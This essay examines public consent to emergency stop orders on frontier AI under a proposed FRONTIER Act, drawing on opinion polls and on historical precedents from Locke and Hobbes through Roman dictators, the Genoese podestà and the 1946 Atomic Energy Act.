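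A simple version for AI would randomly divide 2,000 people into four groups. All would read about the same 45-day stop order, but the groups would differ in whether the Secretary of Commerce or the head of an independent commission issued it, and in whether a judge had to approve it first. With 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six points between two groups could easily be chance. The survey would be cheap by the standards of election polling, but AI pollsters seem to have published very little like it.

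Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether people object to presidents acting alone. Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski (2018) found that people thought less of a president who achieved a policy by acting alone than of one who got the same policy through Congress. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner (2017) found that constitutional objections mattered little compared with whether respondents liked the policy and belonged to the president's party. Reeves and Rogowski's result suggests that a stop order issued by one official would lose some support because of its form, while Christenson and Kriner's suggests that its support would depend mostly on who was president.

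The University of Maryland takes a different approach by showing people the arguments before asking for a decision. In one of its surveys, 60–64% found the arguments against a treaty on autonomous weapons convincing, 74–81% found the arguments in favor convincing, and 74% ultimately supported the treaty. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the same university, a UN agency would monitor and enforce the treaty. By contrast, only 21% in Navigator's October poll chose an international organization as one of the bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. People may accept an overseer they wouldn't have picked if they like its purpose enough, but everyone in the Maryland survey was asked about the same agency, so we can't tell how much the agency raised or lowered support.

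### What voters did in November

The midterm results are weaker evidence of consent to AI oversight than they look. On 3 November, the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. But the areas were not typical of the country. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some measures banned construction, while others only required an extra approval.

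People also had many reasons to vote against a data center. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 1,000 adults explained their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

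The same researchers found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and people may also have adopted their view of data centers from candidates they already liked.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. In the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily. The difference probably comes from the questions, because an issue can matter to many people without being the main reason for their vote. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. A careful legislator would conclude from these results that regulating AI is popular and that few voters will punish her over the details.

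### Fear, trust and who pays

Research on terrorism and disease helps explain why people accept protective powers. Darren Davis and Brian Silver interviewed 1,448 American adults by telephone between mid-November 2001 and mid-January 2002, soon after the attacks of 11 September. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. 45% agreed that it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, while 55% wanted to preserve freedom even at some risk. Support for specific powers varied. About seven in ten would have made it a crime to belong or give money to an organization that supports international terrorism, but only about a third would have let the government record phone calls and monitor email.

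In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Davis and Silver reported that people who felt more threatened were generally more willing to give up liberties, but that those who distrusted the federal government were less willing to do so at any level of fear. African Americans were much less willing than white or Latino respondents, even after controlling for other differences, perhaps because the government had long denied them rights.

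In a much larger study during the COVID-19 pandemic, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries (*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, 2023). Around four in five said they would give up some of their own rights during a crisis. People who worried more about their health were more willing to do so, while poorer people were less willing. Some people changed their answers when given new information, which suggests that they didn't consider their liberties untouchable. Willingness fell as the pandemic went on and then levelled off, but laws passed in a crisis don't automatically weaken as fear subsides.

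People also accept a power more readily when they expect it to be used on somebody else. A few days after the September 2001 attacks, Gallup found that 58% of Americans wanted Arabs, including US citizens, to undergo stricter checks before boarding a plane, and 49% wanted them to carry special identification. Most of those respondents could be confident that the identification requirement would not apply to them.

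The burden of AI regulation appears to fall on a handful of rich companies, so by this reasoning regulation should be very popular. If burden were the main consideration, people who use AI every day should be the most reluctant to support it. They were slightly more reluctant in the USC survey, where 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 84% of people who used it less than monthly. But 76% of people who never used it agreed, so use doesn't explain much. The question didn't include any loss to users, and daily users might answer differently about an order that switched off the model they work with.

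Fear clearly matters for AI too, but people fear different things. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more about AI agents doing harm on their own. The ABC poll found that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and CBS News found that worry about jobs was especially strong among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. Much of the support for restricting AI may therefore come from fear of job losses, which the FRONTIER Act's stop orders couldn't prevent.

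Public trust in both the government and technology companies is low. The AP-NORC poll found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the USC survey, which asked specifically about data centers, 71% didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. People who distrust the government can still want it to step in if they distrust the companies more, but Davis and Silver's results suggest that they will be wary of giving it broad powers.

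Trust also depends on who holds the office. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,005 registered voters surveyed in January 2026 lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident. The overall figure had hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Presumably some Republicans gained confidence when Trump took office and some Democrats lost it. People who approve of a power because of who first holds it may therefore regret it after the next election.

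### Why voters sometimes remove checks

Distrust of powerful companies can also lead voters to want fewer limits on an official. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik explained how in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013). They asked why voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia had approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. In Ecuador, 64% voted yes in 2008.

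In their model, a poor majority wants the government to redistribute money, and a rich minority may manage to organize and bribe the president. Checks and balances stop the president from keeping public money for himself, but they also make him cheap to bribe, because a politician who takes nothing from his office values an extra dollar highly. A president without checks keeps some public money, so the rich have to offer him much more to change his policy. Voters may decide that making him harder to bribe is worth the money he takes.

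A simplified example shows when they would. Suppose the government has $100 for voters. Without checks, the president keeps $20 and voters get $80. With checks, voters get the full $100 unless the rich bribe the president, in which case voters get nothing. If the chance of a bribe is 10%, voters get $90 on average with checks and should keep them. If it is 30%, they get only $70 and do better without checks. At 20%, they should be indifferent.

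For AI, the benefit to voters would be safety instead of money, and "bribe" would have to include lobbying, campaign spending and the promise of a later job. People do fear industry influence. In Verasight's survey, 43% said industry-drafted rules are designed mainly to benefit companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public. Some checks also favor the companies. Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to persuade a judge who did not have to defer to its experts. A voter who expects the companies to have better lawyers might sensibly prefer an official who can act alone.

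But voters also have to believe that this official would act in their interest, and most Americans don't believe the current president would do so on AI. In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 midterm voters, moderates overwhelmingly said Congress was not doing enough to check the presidency, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026). Removing checks also probably wouldn't make an American official harder to buy. In the model, a president's private gains are unrelated to the group that wants to influence him, but an official who held shares in AI companies would gain by helping them, with or without a bribe.

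The model's conditions therefore hold only in part, and for now, under the model, most American voters have little reason to prefer an unchecked regulator. That could change quickly if a disaster happened and people blamed it on lobbying. A popular president who had campaigned against the AI companies could then plausibly ask for a power with no time limit and no review by judges, and many voters might see the judges as the companies' friends.

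### Who appoints the independent experts?

Because people have little trust in companies and politicians, many would rather have someone else regulate AI. Navigator let respondents pick up to three bodies they most trusted to do so. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, and a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%. AI companies got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the options. Because respondents could choose several options, some of those who picked independent experts may also have picked the agency.

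Yann Algan and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in 12 countries between March and December 2020 and found that trust in scientists was the main factor behind support for pandemic restrictions such as distancing rules. Trust in government had a less consistent effect, and tended to reduce support where the government and scientists gave different advice. So putting experts in charge of AI oversight would probably make people more willing to accept it. But AI experts disagree more openly about the size of the danger than epidemiologists did about whether the virus was spreading, and many of those who know frontier models best work or have worked for the companies that build them.

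Independent experts have no power over a company until a law gives it to them. Somebody has to write that law, choose the experts, pay them and decide when to replace them. If the President appoints them, a voter who trusts neither party still has to rely on a party she distrusts. If the companies choose them, as developers would choose their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, she has to rely on people she trusts even less. The term "independent experts" describes the people she would like to have in charge, but not how they would get that power.

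The "bipartisan" agency in the Harvard CAPS/Harris question has a similar but smaller gap. Some American commissions limit the number of members from one party, so that members from the other party can object and publish their dissent. This might satisfy people who distrust both parties but trust each to watch the other. The President still usually nominates the members, and whether a law can protect them from him is a separate question.

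The polls also show some confusion about what people want from companies. In May 2026, 54% of 1,002 registered voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Some may have meant that companies should make their own products safe, and others that companies should write the rules, but only the second group would be agreeing to self-regulation.

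### What citizens' assemblies have debated

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen largely by lottery to resemble the population. Its members hear from experts, discuss a question for several days and make recommendations. An assembly gives people more of a chance than a poll does to learn what they are agreeing to.

In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the British public as a Citizens' Biometrics Council to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. They asked for new legislation and an independent body with real authority over how organizations use these systems. In November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, an 11-member People's Panel on AI asked for a global governing body that would include citizens. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI. None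 of the three groups seems to have debated who should be able to stop a frontier model, for how long, or with whose approval.

Citizens' assemblies can handle questions that precise. In April 2017, the 99 members of Ireland's assembly on abortion voted by 87% against keeping an article of the constitution as it was. After hearing from lawyers about what each option would mean, they voted on whether to delegate the matter to parliament or settle it in the constitution, and 57% chose parliament. A similar group could spend a weekend on the FRONTIER Act's 45 days and then vote on whether the Secretary of Commerce should have them.

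## Historical accounts of accepting a protector before knowing the abuses

People have often given a ruler power over them in exchange for protection and limited that power only later, if at all. John Locke thought they did so partly because they had never seen such power misused, which implies that people who know some history should be much less likely to make the same mistake. But several ancient writers describe communities that accepted a ruler even though they had been warned of the danger or could have seen it for themselves.

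### Locke's innocent first ages

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, which appeared in late 1689, Locke held that people were naturally free and that lawful government needed their agreement. He therefore had to explain why most of the earliest governments on record were rule by one man, with no conditions attached.

Locke gave several reasons why free people might have chosen rule by one man. Children grew up obeying a father who usually treated them well, so such rule was familiar, and it was also the simplest arrangement to think of. Early communities were poor, so there was little for a ruler to covet and not much to argue about. Their members trusted one another more than they trusted outsiders, so they mainly wanted a general. Locke thought the kings of Native American peoples still fitted this description, since they commanded absolutely in war but had little power in peacetime.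 Because nobody had lived under a tyrant, people didn't think to divide power among several people.

In Locke's account, wealth changed this. Rulers had more to gain from their office, and flatterers taught them that their interests differed from their subjects'. People looked for ways to restrain them only after this. In an earlier passage, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 07-09*, Locke emphasizes succession more. People had trusted one good man, and the "negligent and unforeseeing innocence of the first ages" let that trust become a custom that gave worse men the same power. As a remedy, he proposed a legislature of many people who had to live under the laws they made.

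Locke supported his account with a passage by Richard Hooker, an English theologian of the 1590s. Hooker suggested that people first left everything to their rulers' discretion, found that this remedy "did indeed but increase the sore which it should have cured", and then turned to written laws so that everyone could know the duties and penalties in advance. Hooker's account was also conjecture, as he introduced it with "it may be".

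In *How Reason Does Lead Men to Make Human Laws*, Hooker also held that a society's agreement binds later generations, even after five hundred years, unless the society as a whole revokes it. This argument is in tension with the story Locke took from him. People who accepted a protector without foreseeing the abuses would have bound descendants who knew of them, and those descendants would need something close to a general agreement to get out.

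Locke had almost no direct evidence for the innocence of early peoples. He acknowledged that government is older than written records, and he relied on the Bible, classical history and travelers' reports. His other reasons would lead to much the same result even if these peoples were not innocent. People who own almost nothing and expect an attack soon have good reason to choose a general quickly and worry about his character later.

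### Hobbes's case for accepting the danger

Thomas Hobbes thought people should accept a protector with unlimited power, knowing the risks. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war had killed a larger share of the English population than most wars since.

Hobbes argued that without a common power, even peaceful people have a reason to strike first, because they can't be sure their neighbors won't. They also have no reason to plant crops that others will take. To escape this, people promise one another to obey one ruler or assembly. The ruler makes no promise in return and so can't break the agreement. Hobbes thought limits on the ruler wouldn't help, because whoever could enforce them would be the real ruler, and people would then need protection from him. He admitted that subjects might suffer under such a government, but considered this minor compared with civil war. But he thought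 they could resist anyone who tried to kill them, and that they owed obedience only as long as the ruler could protect them.

Locke replied that people would be foolish to guard against polecats and foxes but think it "safety, to be devoured by lions". An absolute ruler may well stop his subjects from hurting each other, but a farmer does the same for his working animals because he profits from them. If the ruler himself harms his subjects, they have no judge to turn to.

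They disagree mainly about whether a government with limited powers can keep the peace. Hobbes compared unlimited government with no government, and on that comparison he has a strong case. But in many governments a parliament, courts and a head of state have limited one another without any being supreme in his sense, and most of those governments haven't collapsed into civil war. An argument for emergency powers over AI can have the same flaw if it compares an unrestricted stop order with a catastrophe and leaves out a restricted stop order.

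### Hume on force and habit

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), agreed with Locke that the first governments must have rested on consent, because people are roughly equal in strength and no one could have subdued a multitude alone. But he thought this consent was very limited, and that nobody had agreed to create an office with general powers. A chieftain who had become influential in war would step in when some particular need arose. People found this useful, so he stepped in more often, until obeying him became a habit.

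Hume wrote that nearly all governments on record began with conquest or usurpation. He also explained how a leader with a small army can rule a population a hundred times its size. The leader keeps his opponents from meeting, so none of them knows how many others would join a revolt. Even his own followers may want him gone but not dare to tell each other. Hume applied the argument to the revolution of 1688, which Locke had supported, writing that a majority of 700 people changed the succession for nearly ten million.

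People obey a new ruler from fear, and later generations obey his family because they grew up doing so. Hume still thought they had a duty to obey, because society couldn't survive without government. He thought a supposed promise to obey added nothing to that reason. Where consent did exist, he called it the "best and most sacred" foundation of government.

Hume didn't count governments systematically, so his "almost all" is hard to check. He and Locke also disagree less than they seem to, because Hume's examples come from recorded history and Locke was mostly describing what happened before it. Hume's observation about gratitude is a stronger objection to Locke. Hume wrote that people across the Roman world were grateful to Augustus for an authority he had established by violence. If people can be sincerely glad of a power they were never asked about, their later approval is poor evidence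 of how it began.

### Communities that heard a warning

In the Bible (1 Samuel 8), the elders of Israel ask the aging prophet Samuel for a king. His sons, who serve as judges, take bribes, and the elders want someone to lead them in battle, as other nations have. Samuel warns that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens, their best fields for his officials and a tenth of their grain and flocks, and that God will not answer when they cry out. The people still insist on a king.

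Many scholars think an editor wrote this warning and attributed it to Samuel after the reigns of kings such as Solomon, who used forced labor. Isaac Mendelsohn argued in 1956 that it matches the practices of Canaanite kings from before Israel had a monarchy, in which case the elders could have learned about the abuses from their neighbors. The chapter isn't a transcript on either view, but whoever wrote it evidently found it believable that people who had been warned would still choose a king, because they were tired of corrupt judges and afraid of their enemies. Locke quotes the elders' request as evidence that early kings were mainly generals, but leaves out the warning just before it.

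Aristotle tells a similar story in his *Rhetoric*. The people of Himera, a Greek city in Sicily, had made Phalaris their general with full powers and were about to vote him a bodyguard. The poet Stesichorus told them about a horse that had a meadow to itself until a stag came and spoiled the grass. The horse asked a man to help it get revenge. He agreed on the condition that the horse wear a bridle and let him ride it carrying javelins, and the horse ended up as his slave. Stesichorus told the citizens that they were already wearing the bridle, and that Phalaris would be on their backs if they granted him the bodyguard.

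The occasion of the fable is doubtful, since a later writer, Conon, told the same story about a different ruler. Aristotle used the story to show how fables persuade and didn't report how the city voted. Still, the fable's political reasoning is clear. The horse could see the bridle, but it was thinking about the stag. A city can dismiss a general who has no armed men of his own, so the guard was a bigger concession than the office.

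In the same chapter, Aristotle gives a fable for the opposite side. Aesop, defending a politician on trial for his life on Samos, described a fox covered in ticks that refused a hedgehog's offer to remove them. The fox explained that these ticks were already full and that hungry ones would replace them. People may likewise keep a ruler whose abuses they know because they know even less about the next one.

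Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, describes how Deioces, a Mede who wanted to rule, created the demand for his own protection. Deioces built a reputation as a fair judge in a lawless country. When people from other villages had come to depend on him, he stopped judging, saying he couldn't neglect his own affairs. Robbery increased, and the Medes held a meeting and made him king. Herodotus suspects that Deioces' friends did most of the talking there. Deioces demanded a palace and a bodyguard, withdrew from public view and placed spies throughout the country. Historians mostly treat this as legend. Assyrian records mention a local ruler called Daiukku, whom King Sargon II deported in 715 BC, but there is little reason to think he founded a kingdom.

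Peisistratus first took power in Athens in about 561 BC. Herodotus says that he wounded himself and his mules, drove into the marketplace and claimed that his enemies had attacked him, though the faked wound may be an invention. The Athenians, who admired him for his victories over the neighboring city of Megara, gave him a guard of men with clubs, which he used to seize the Acropolis. Plutarch, writing more than six centuries after the events, adds that the decree allowed fifty guards but that nobody checked how many he kept. Herodotus also says that Peisistratus left the laws alone and governed well. His son Hippias became much harsher, which fits Locke's worry about successors.

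The Athenians may have been naive, but the people of Syracuse had less excuse because the story of Peisistratus was well known by their time. In 405 BC, the historian Diodorus reports, their general Dionysius staged an attack on himself, received 600 guards and became a tyrant. But Carthage had just destroyed the nearby city of Acragas, so the Syracusans badly needed a general. Dionysius had also arranged for the vote on the guards to be held in Leontini, an outpost full of exiles and foreigners, where few Syracusans would attend. The case is therefore better evidence of fear and a hand-picked electorate than of ignorance.

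All these stories come from writers who knew, or thought they knew, how things had turned out. Few people would have recorded a warning about a general who later gave up his command peacefully, because it would have made a dull story. So we can't use them to estimate how often protectors became tyrants. They do show that educated people in the ancient world understood the danger well, including the danger of giving a popular leader his own armed men.

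### Why Roman dictators used to resign

The Romans set limits on the emergency office of dictator from an early date. Their heads of government were two consuls, elected each year. When the Senate asked for a dictator, one of the consuls named one for a particular task, such as fighting a war, putting down a revolt, or holding elections while the consuls were away. The dictator could override other officials, but he had to resign when he finished the task or after six months, whichever came first.

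The first Roman dictator is traditionally dated to around 500 BC, and the stories about the early ones are partly legend. In the most famous story, Cincinnatus leaves his plow, rescues an army and resigns on the sixteenth day. The evidence is better for the third century BC. Dictators did generally resign, often well before their terms ended. The Romans appointed more than seventy of them before letting the custom lapse after 202 BC.

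A dictator's six-month limit needed somebody to enforce it. Livy tells of another emergency body, the ten men who received a year to write laws in 451 BC. A second board followed them and stayed on when its term expired, until soldiers and ordinary citizens walked out of the city in protest. Machiavelli pointed out in his *Discourses on Livy* that the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes (officials who defended ordinary citizens) kept their positions under a dictator. But the Romans had suspended the consuls and tribunes for the ten men, so nobody with any authority was left to make them leave. The story of the ten is partly legend as well, but Machiavelli's explanation is convincing. A dictator also couldn't easily have turned the citizens he commanded against Rome, because they expected to go back to their farms.

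That last condition had disappeared by the time Sulla revived the office in 82 BC. He had captured Rome with soldiers who depended on him for land and plunder, and both consuls were dead. An obliging official got a law passed that made him dictator, with no end date, to write laws and settle the state. The law also approved his past actions. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He chose to resign within about three years.

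Julius Caesar removed the time limit on the Roman dictatorship in stages. He was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year in 48, for ten years in 46 and for life in early 44. Each extension was lawful in form and made the next easier to justify. After Caesar's murder, Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the dictatorship. The next year, Antony and two allies took similar powers under another title for five years, a term they later extended. Abolishing the title achieved very little while the same few men commanded the armies.

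In 22 BC, during a food shortage, a Roman crowd demanded that Augustus become dictator. He refused, but agreed to take charge of the grain supply. Older people in the crowd could remember Caesar's dictatorship, and some of their parents had lived through Sulla's killings, so they knew what a dictator could do. But they were hungry, and probably more afraid of another civil war than of Augustus.

### The outsider who governed Genoa

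Many Americans want independent experts to regulate AI because they trust neither politicians nor companies. Italian cities of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had a similar distrust of their leading families, so they hired a *podestà* from another city to serve as chief magistrate and judge, usually for six months or a year. He brought his own judges and guards and could not marry into local families or do business with them. When his term ended, he had to stay for an audit, in which citizens could bring complaints against him.

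In *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006), the economic historian Avner Greif explains how Genoa came to accept a podestà, a governor brought in from outside the city. Rival clans had fought over the city's government for years. They agreed to the arrangement in the 1190s, when the German emperor was pressing them to provide ships for his conquest of Sicily. Greif thinks the podestà succeeded because he was strong enough to decide a fight between clans but too weak to win one alone.

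Suppose two clans have 100 fighters each and the podestà has 20. If one clan attacks, he joins the other, and the attacker faces 120, so it does better to keep the peace. With 20 men he can't seize the city. He also has little reason to help a clan take over, because once it controls Genoa it no longer needs to pay him. But if one clan grows to 130 fighters, he and the weaker clan together can't stop it.

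The other rules supported this balance. A man with no relatives or property in Genoa had less reason to favor a clan, and the short term left him little time to form such ties. The audit made taking bribes risky as long as the city could keep him there until it finished, so cities often held back part of his salary. These rules would have been nearly useless if one clan had been able to appoint, pay and audit him. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own verifier, which is closer to letting every clan hire its own podestà.

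Greif's model also explains how the podestà system failed. The system gave rival clans reason to stay armed, because a clan that disarmed would have invited an attack that the podestà could no longer prevent. In 1270 the Doria and Spinola families took control of Genoa together. They kept a podestà, but he no longer decided who ruled. In Ferrara, an assembly made Obizzo d'Este lord for life in 1264 while his family's supporters dominated the city. Greif fitted his model to events he already knew about in a single city, Genoa, so it is a plausible explanation rather than a tested one. Still, the failures happened where the model would predict them, in cities where one side had become too strong.

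### A test from ancient Iraq

Locke and Hume could only argue from examples, but economists have recently tried to test whether governments arise because people need something or because someone powerful wants to take from them.

*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) studies southern Iraq, where some of the first states formed. In about 2850 BC, heavy rain far upstream made the rivers break their banks and change course, probably within weeks. Farmers who lost their river could leave, become nomads or dig long canals, which required several communities to work together. New states should have appeared where the water had gone if people create governments to solve shared problems, or where farmland was still productive if elites create them to tax people.

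The researchers divided the region into squares of five by five kilometers and followed them through five archaeological periods between 3900 and 2700 BC. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water stayed the same. For example, if the share of squares belonging to a state rose by 20 percentage points in squares that lost their river and by 6 points in the others, the estimated effect of losing the river would be 14 points. Subtracting the 6 points removes changes that happened across the whole region.

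Allen and colleagues' actual estimate was also 14 points, which is large given that on average only 6% of the squares belonged to a state. The effect came entirely from new states, not from old ones expanding. Squares that lost the river also became 12 points more likely to have a canal, and records of tribute to the government roughly doubled in the nearest cities. The study lists one walled city in the period before the shift and nine in the period after.

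States formed in only some of the places where people needed water. The effect on state formation was 18 points in densely settled areas and 3 in sparse ones. It was 22 points where settlements lay along the slope, so one canal could serve several, and about zero where they didn't. Elsewhere people seem to have decided that a government wasn't worth it and moved away, a real choice that Hume thought most subjects never had.

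The early rulers were also weak. They had no direct, enforceable authority over individuals and worked through the heads of extended families, probably together with assemblies. In this they resembled Hume's chieftain. Allen and colleagues mention in a footnote that historians think assemblies began to lose their role in decisions, and slavery became more important, from about 2000 BC. So the order of events resembles Locke's, with cooperation first and oppression later, but more than 800 years separated the two, and nobody knows what the first farmers expected.

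These results are good evidence that need mattered, but weaker evidence of consent. The clay tablets can show that people paid tribute, but not whether they paid willingly. Each archaeological period lasted about two centuries or more, which is too long to tell whether a council of farmers hired a ruler to organize the canal or a strongman dug it first and charged for the water. A strongman could have planned this, since people who depend on a single canal are easy to tax.

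### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied the other possibility in a place where he could interview witnesses. He started from an idea of the economist Mancur Olson. A gang that passes through a village once has no reason to leave anything behind. A gang that stays can take a share every year, but only if the villagers keep producing, so it takes less and keeps other thieves away. Olson called the gang that stays a stationary bandit and suggested that states might have started this way.

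For an early version of *On the Origins of States*, Sánchez de la Sierra organized surveys of households and village elders in 380 war-torn areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He reconstructed which armed groups had been present over the years and compared how they behaved when the price of a mineral rose. The price changes came from the world market, so the villages and armed groups hadn't caused them.

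Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) reports in *On the Origins of the State* that armed groups in Congo behaved differently depending on whether they could see what miners produced. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, provided protection and collected an illegal customs duty. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and set up mining visas, taxes and an administration. Villagers were better off with a "stationary bandit", a militia or Congolese army unit that stayed and taxed them, than without one. In the 2018 version, Sánchez de la Sierra concludes that armed groups may create functions of a state "to better expropriate", and that this can still raise welfare, depending on what the groups want.

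A villager in such a place might sensibly prefer the militia that stays. But her preference is weak evidence of consent, because she is choosing between armed groups, and people like the ones she is paying make the alternative bad. Deioces put the Medes in a similar position when he stopped judging their disputes.

The protection also lasts only as long as the group expects to stay. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a government military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages, the rebels turned to plundering them. This suggests a drawback of short terms in office, since an official who leaves in six months has less reason to care about next year's harvest. The Italian cities dealt with this by auditing the podestà before he could go home, and without an audit a short term may be worse than a longer one.

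The Iraqi and Congolese results are compatible. In Iraq, no ruler seems to have had much force at first, and farmers could walk away, whereas in Congo the armed groups were already there. Whether a government starts because people want one or because someone imposes it by force probably depends a lot on whether somebody nearby already has an army when the need arises.

### How much ignorance explains

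People accepted a protector for three recurring reasons: an urgent need, such as an enemy, a famine or a lack of water; trust in a particular person; and having no better option. Ignorance of abuses is harder to find as a reason. If it were the main cause, people who had seen or heard of abuses should have refused the power or limited it. The Genoese did limit it, but the crowd of 22 BC knew as much about the abuse of power and still asked for a dictator. The Genoese clans differed mainly in their bargaining position, because each was strong enough to reject an arrangement it disliked, unlike a hungry crowd or a city expecting a Carthaginian army.

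People seem to accept a protector mostly because of need and weakness, while ignorance better explains why they forget to set some terms. The Athenians knew they were giving Peisistratus armed men but apparently didn't think to count them. People who trusted a good ruler often had no plan for his successor. Locke was partly right about such cases, although people lacked knowledge about a particular person or detail, not about whether power can corrupt.

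Some of this history fits AI oversight badly. A Secretary of Commerce has no private army, and the companies that would receive a stop order are rich and have excellent lawyers. The courts and Congress would stay in place, as the consuls did under a Roman dictator. Legislators in 2026 also know well that such powers can be abused, and the FRONTIER Act already contains deadlines, written findings and judicial review. But under the bill, the official who decides whether the danger is imminent also gains power from that decision, and the older warnings apply better to that feature.

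Legislators also know less than the Romans did about how long an emergency lasts. Six months was roughly a campaigning season, and after centuries of war the Romans had a good idea of what a general could finish in that time. The bill's 45- and 90-day periods are guesses, because nobody has yet had to contain a dangerous frontier model under a stop order.

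## Atomic energy as a precedent at home and abroad

In autumn 1945, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy, a technology that had just destroyed two cities and that few people outside a secret army program understood. No agency had held such power before, so there was no record of abuses to study. Scientists warned loudly against military control, which was the abuse they expected. Over the next thirty years, the civilian agency they had asked for committed some of the worst abuses.

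### The War Department writes a bill

The War Department began preparing a law on atomic energy before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In June 1945, a committee advising the Secretary of War asked one of its members, George Harrison, to draft legislation, and he gave the job to two of the department's lawyers. They modeled their proposed agency on the Manhattan Project, the army's program to build the bomb. It would be a commission of five civilians and four military members, with broad power to run laboratories, acquire property and regulate every form of atomic energy.

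The result, the May–Johnson bill, reached Congress on 3 October. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, told the House that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of America's wartime science, agreed with him. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years (Garisto, *December 1945*, 2021). The House committee closed its hearings after one day.

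Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories were furious. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. According to the Nuclear Museum, they got help from Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, who objected that the bill would have the government judge how people could best do research. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement that sought civilian control of research at home and some form of international control.

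The scientists also had a personal interest, since the secrecy rules would have applied to them and many wanted to publish again. Some of their most famous colleagues disagreed. Enrico Fermi thought the bill acceptable. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, did too, but with misgivings.

The protests made the House committee reopen its hearings, and President Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a different bill. It proposed a commission of five full-time civilians. Atomic Archive reports that Groves complained about weak security and too little military involvement, and that he thought more eminent people would serve if the job were part-time.

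### What the scientists won

In February 1946, the public learned that Soviet spies had obtained atomic information in Canada. Senators then rewrote McMahon's bill. They turned a section meant to encourage the sharing of scientific information into one that controlled it, and gave a new Military Liaison Committee the right to advise the commission. The House passed the bill by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

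The McMahon Act made all data about making atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or using that material for power secret unless the commission released it. This included ideas that a private citizen worked out alone. The maximum penalty for disclosure with intent to injure the United States was death. The scientists had won a civilian commission in place of a partly military one, but accepted a harsher secrecy law than the one they had campaigned against.

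The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the American atomic program from the army in January 1947. Civilian control had a practical effect in 1948, when Truman refused the armed forces' request to take custody of the bombs. But the American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Elected presidents approved the expansion, so the military had not taken control from civilians. Still, the growth would have disappointed anyone who had supported a civilian commission in the hope that it would restrain the arms race.

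### Secrecy and the Oppenheimer hearing

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, nearly all without their informed consent. In April 1947, a commission official told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Those documents would not have helped an enemy build a better bomb, and the secrecy protected the commission from the public. Most of the patients' families learned the truth only in the 1990s.

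In 1953, a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Officials already knew about his left-wing friends and had cleared him anyway. But since then he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission suspended his security clearance and held a hearing in April and May 1954. The FBI tapped his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss, while the commission denied the lawyers some of the documents used against him. A three-man board found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld that decision 4–1 on 29 June, one day before his consulting contract would have expired.

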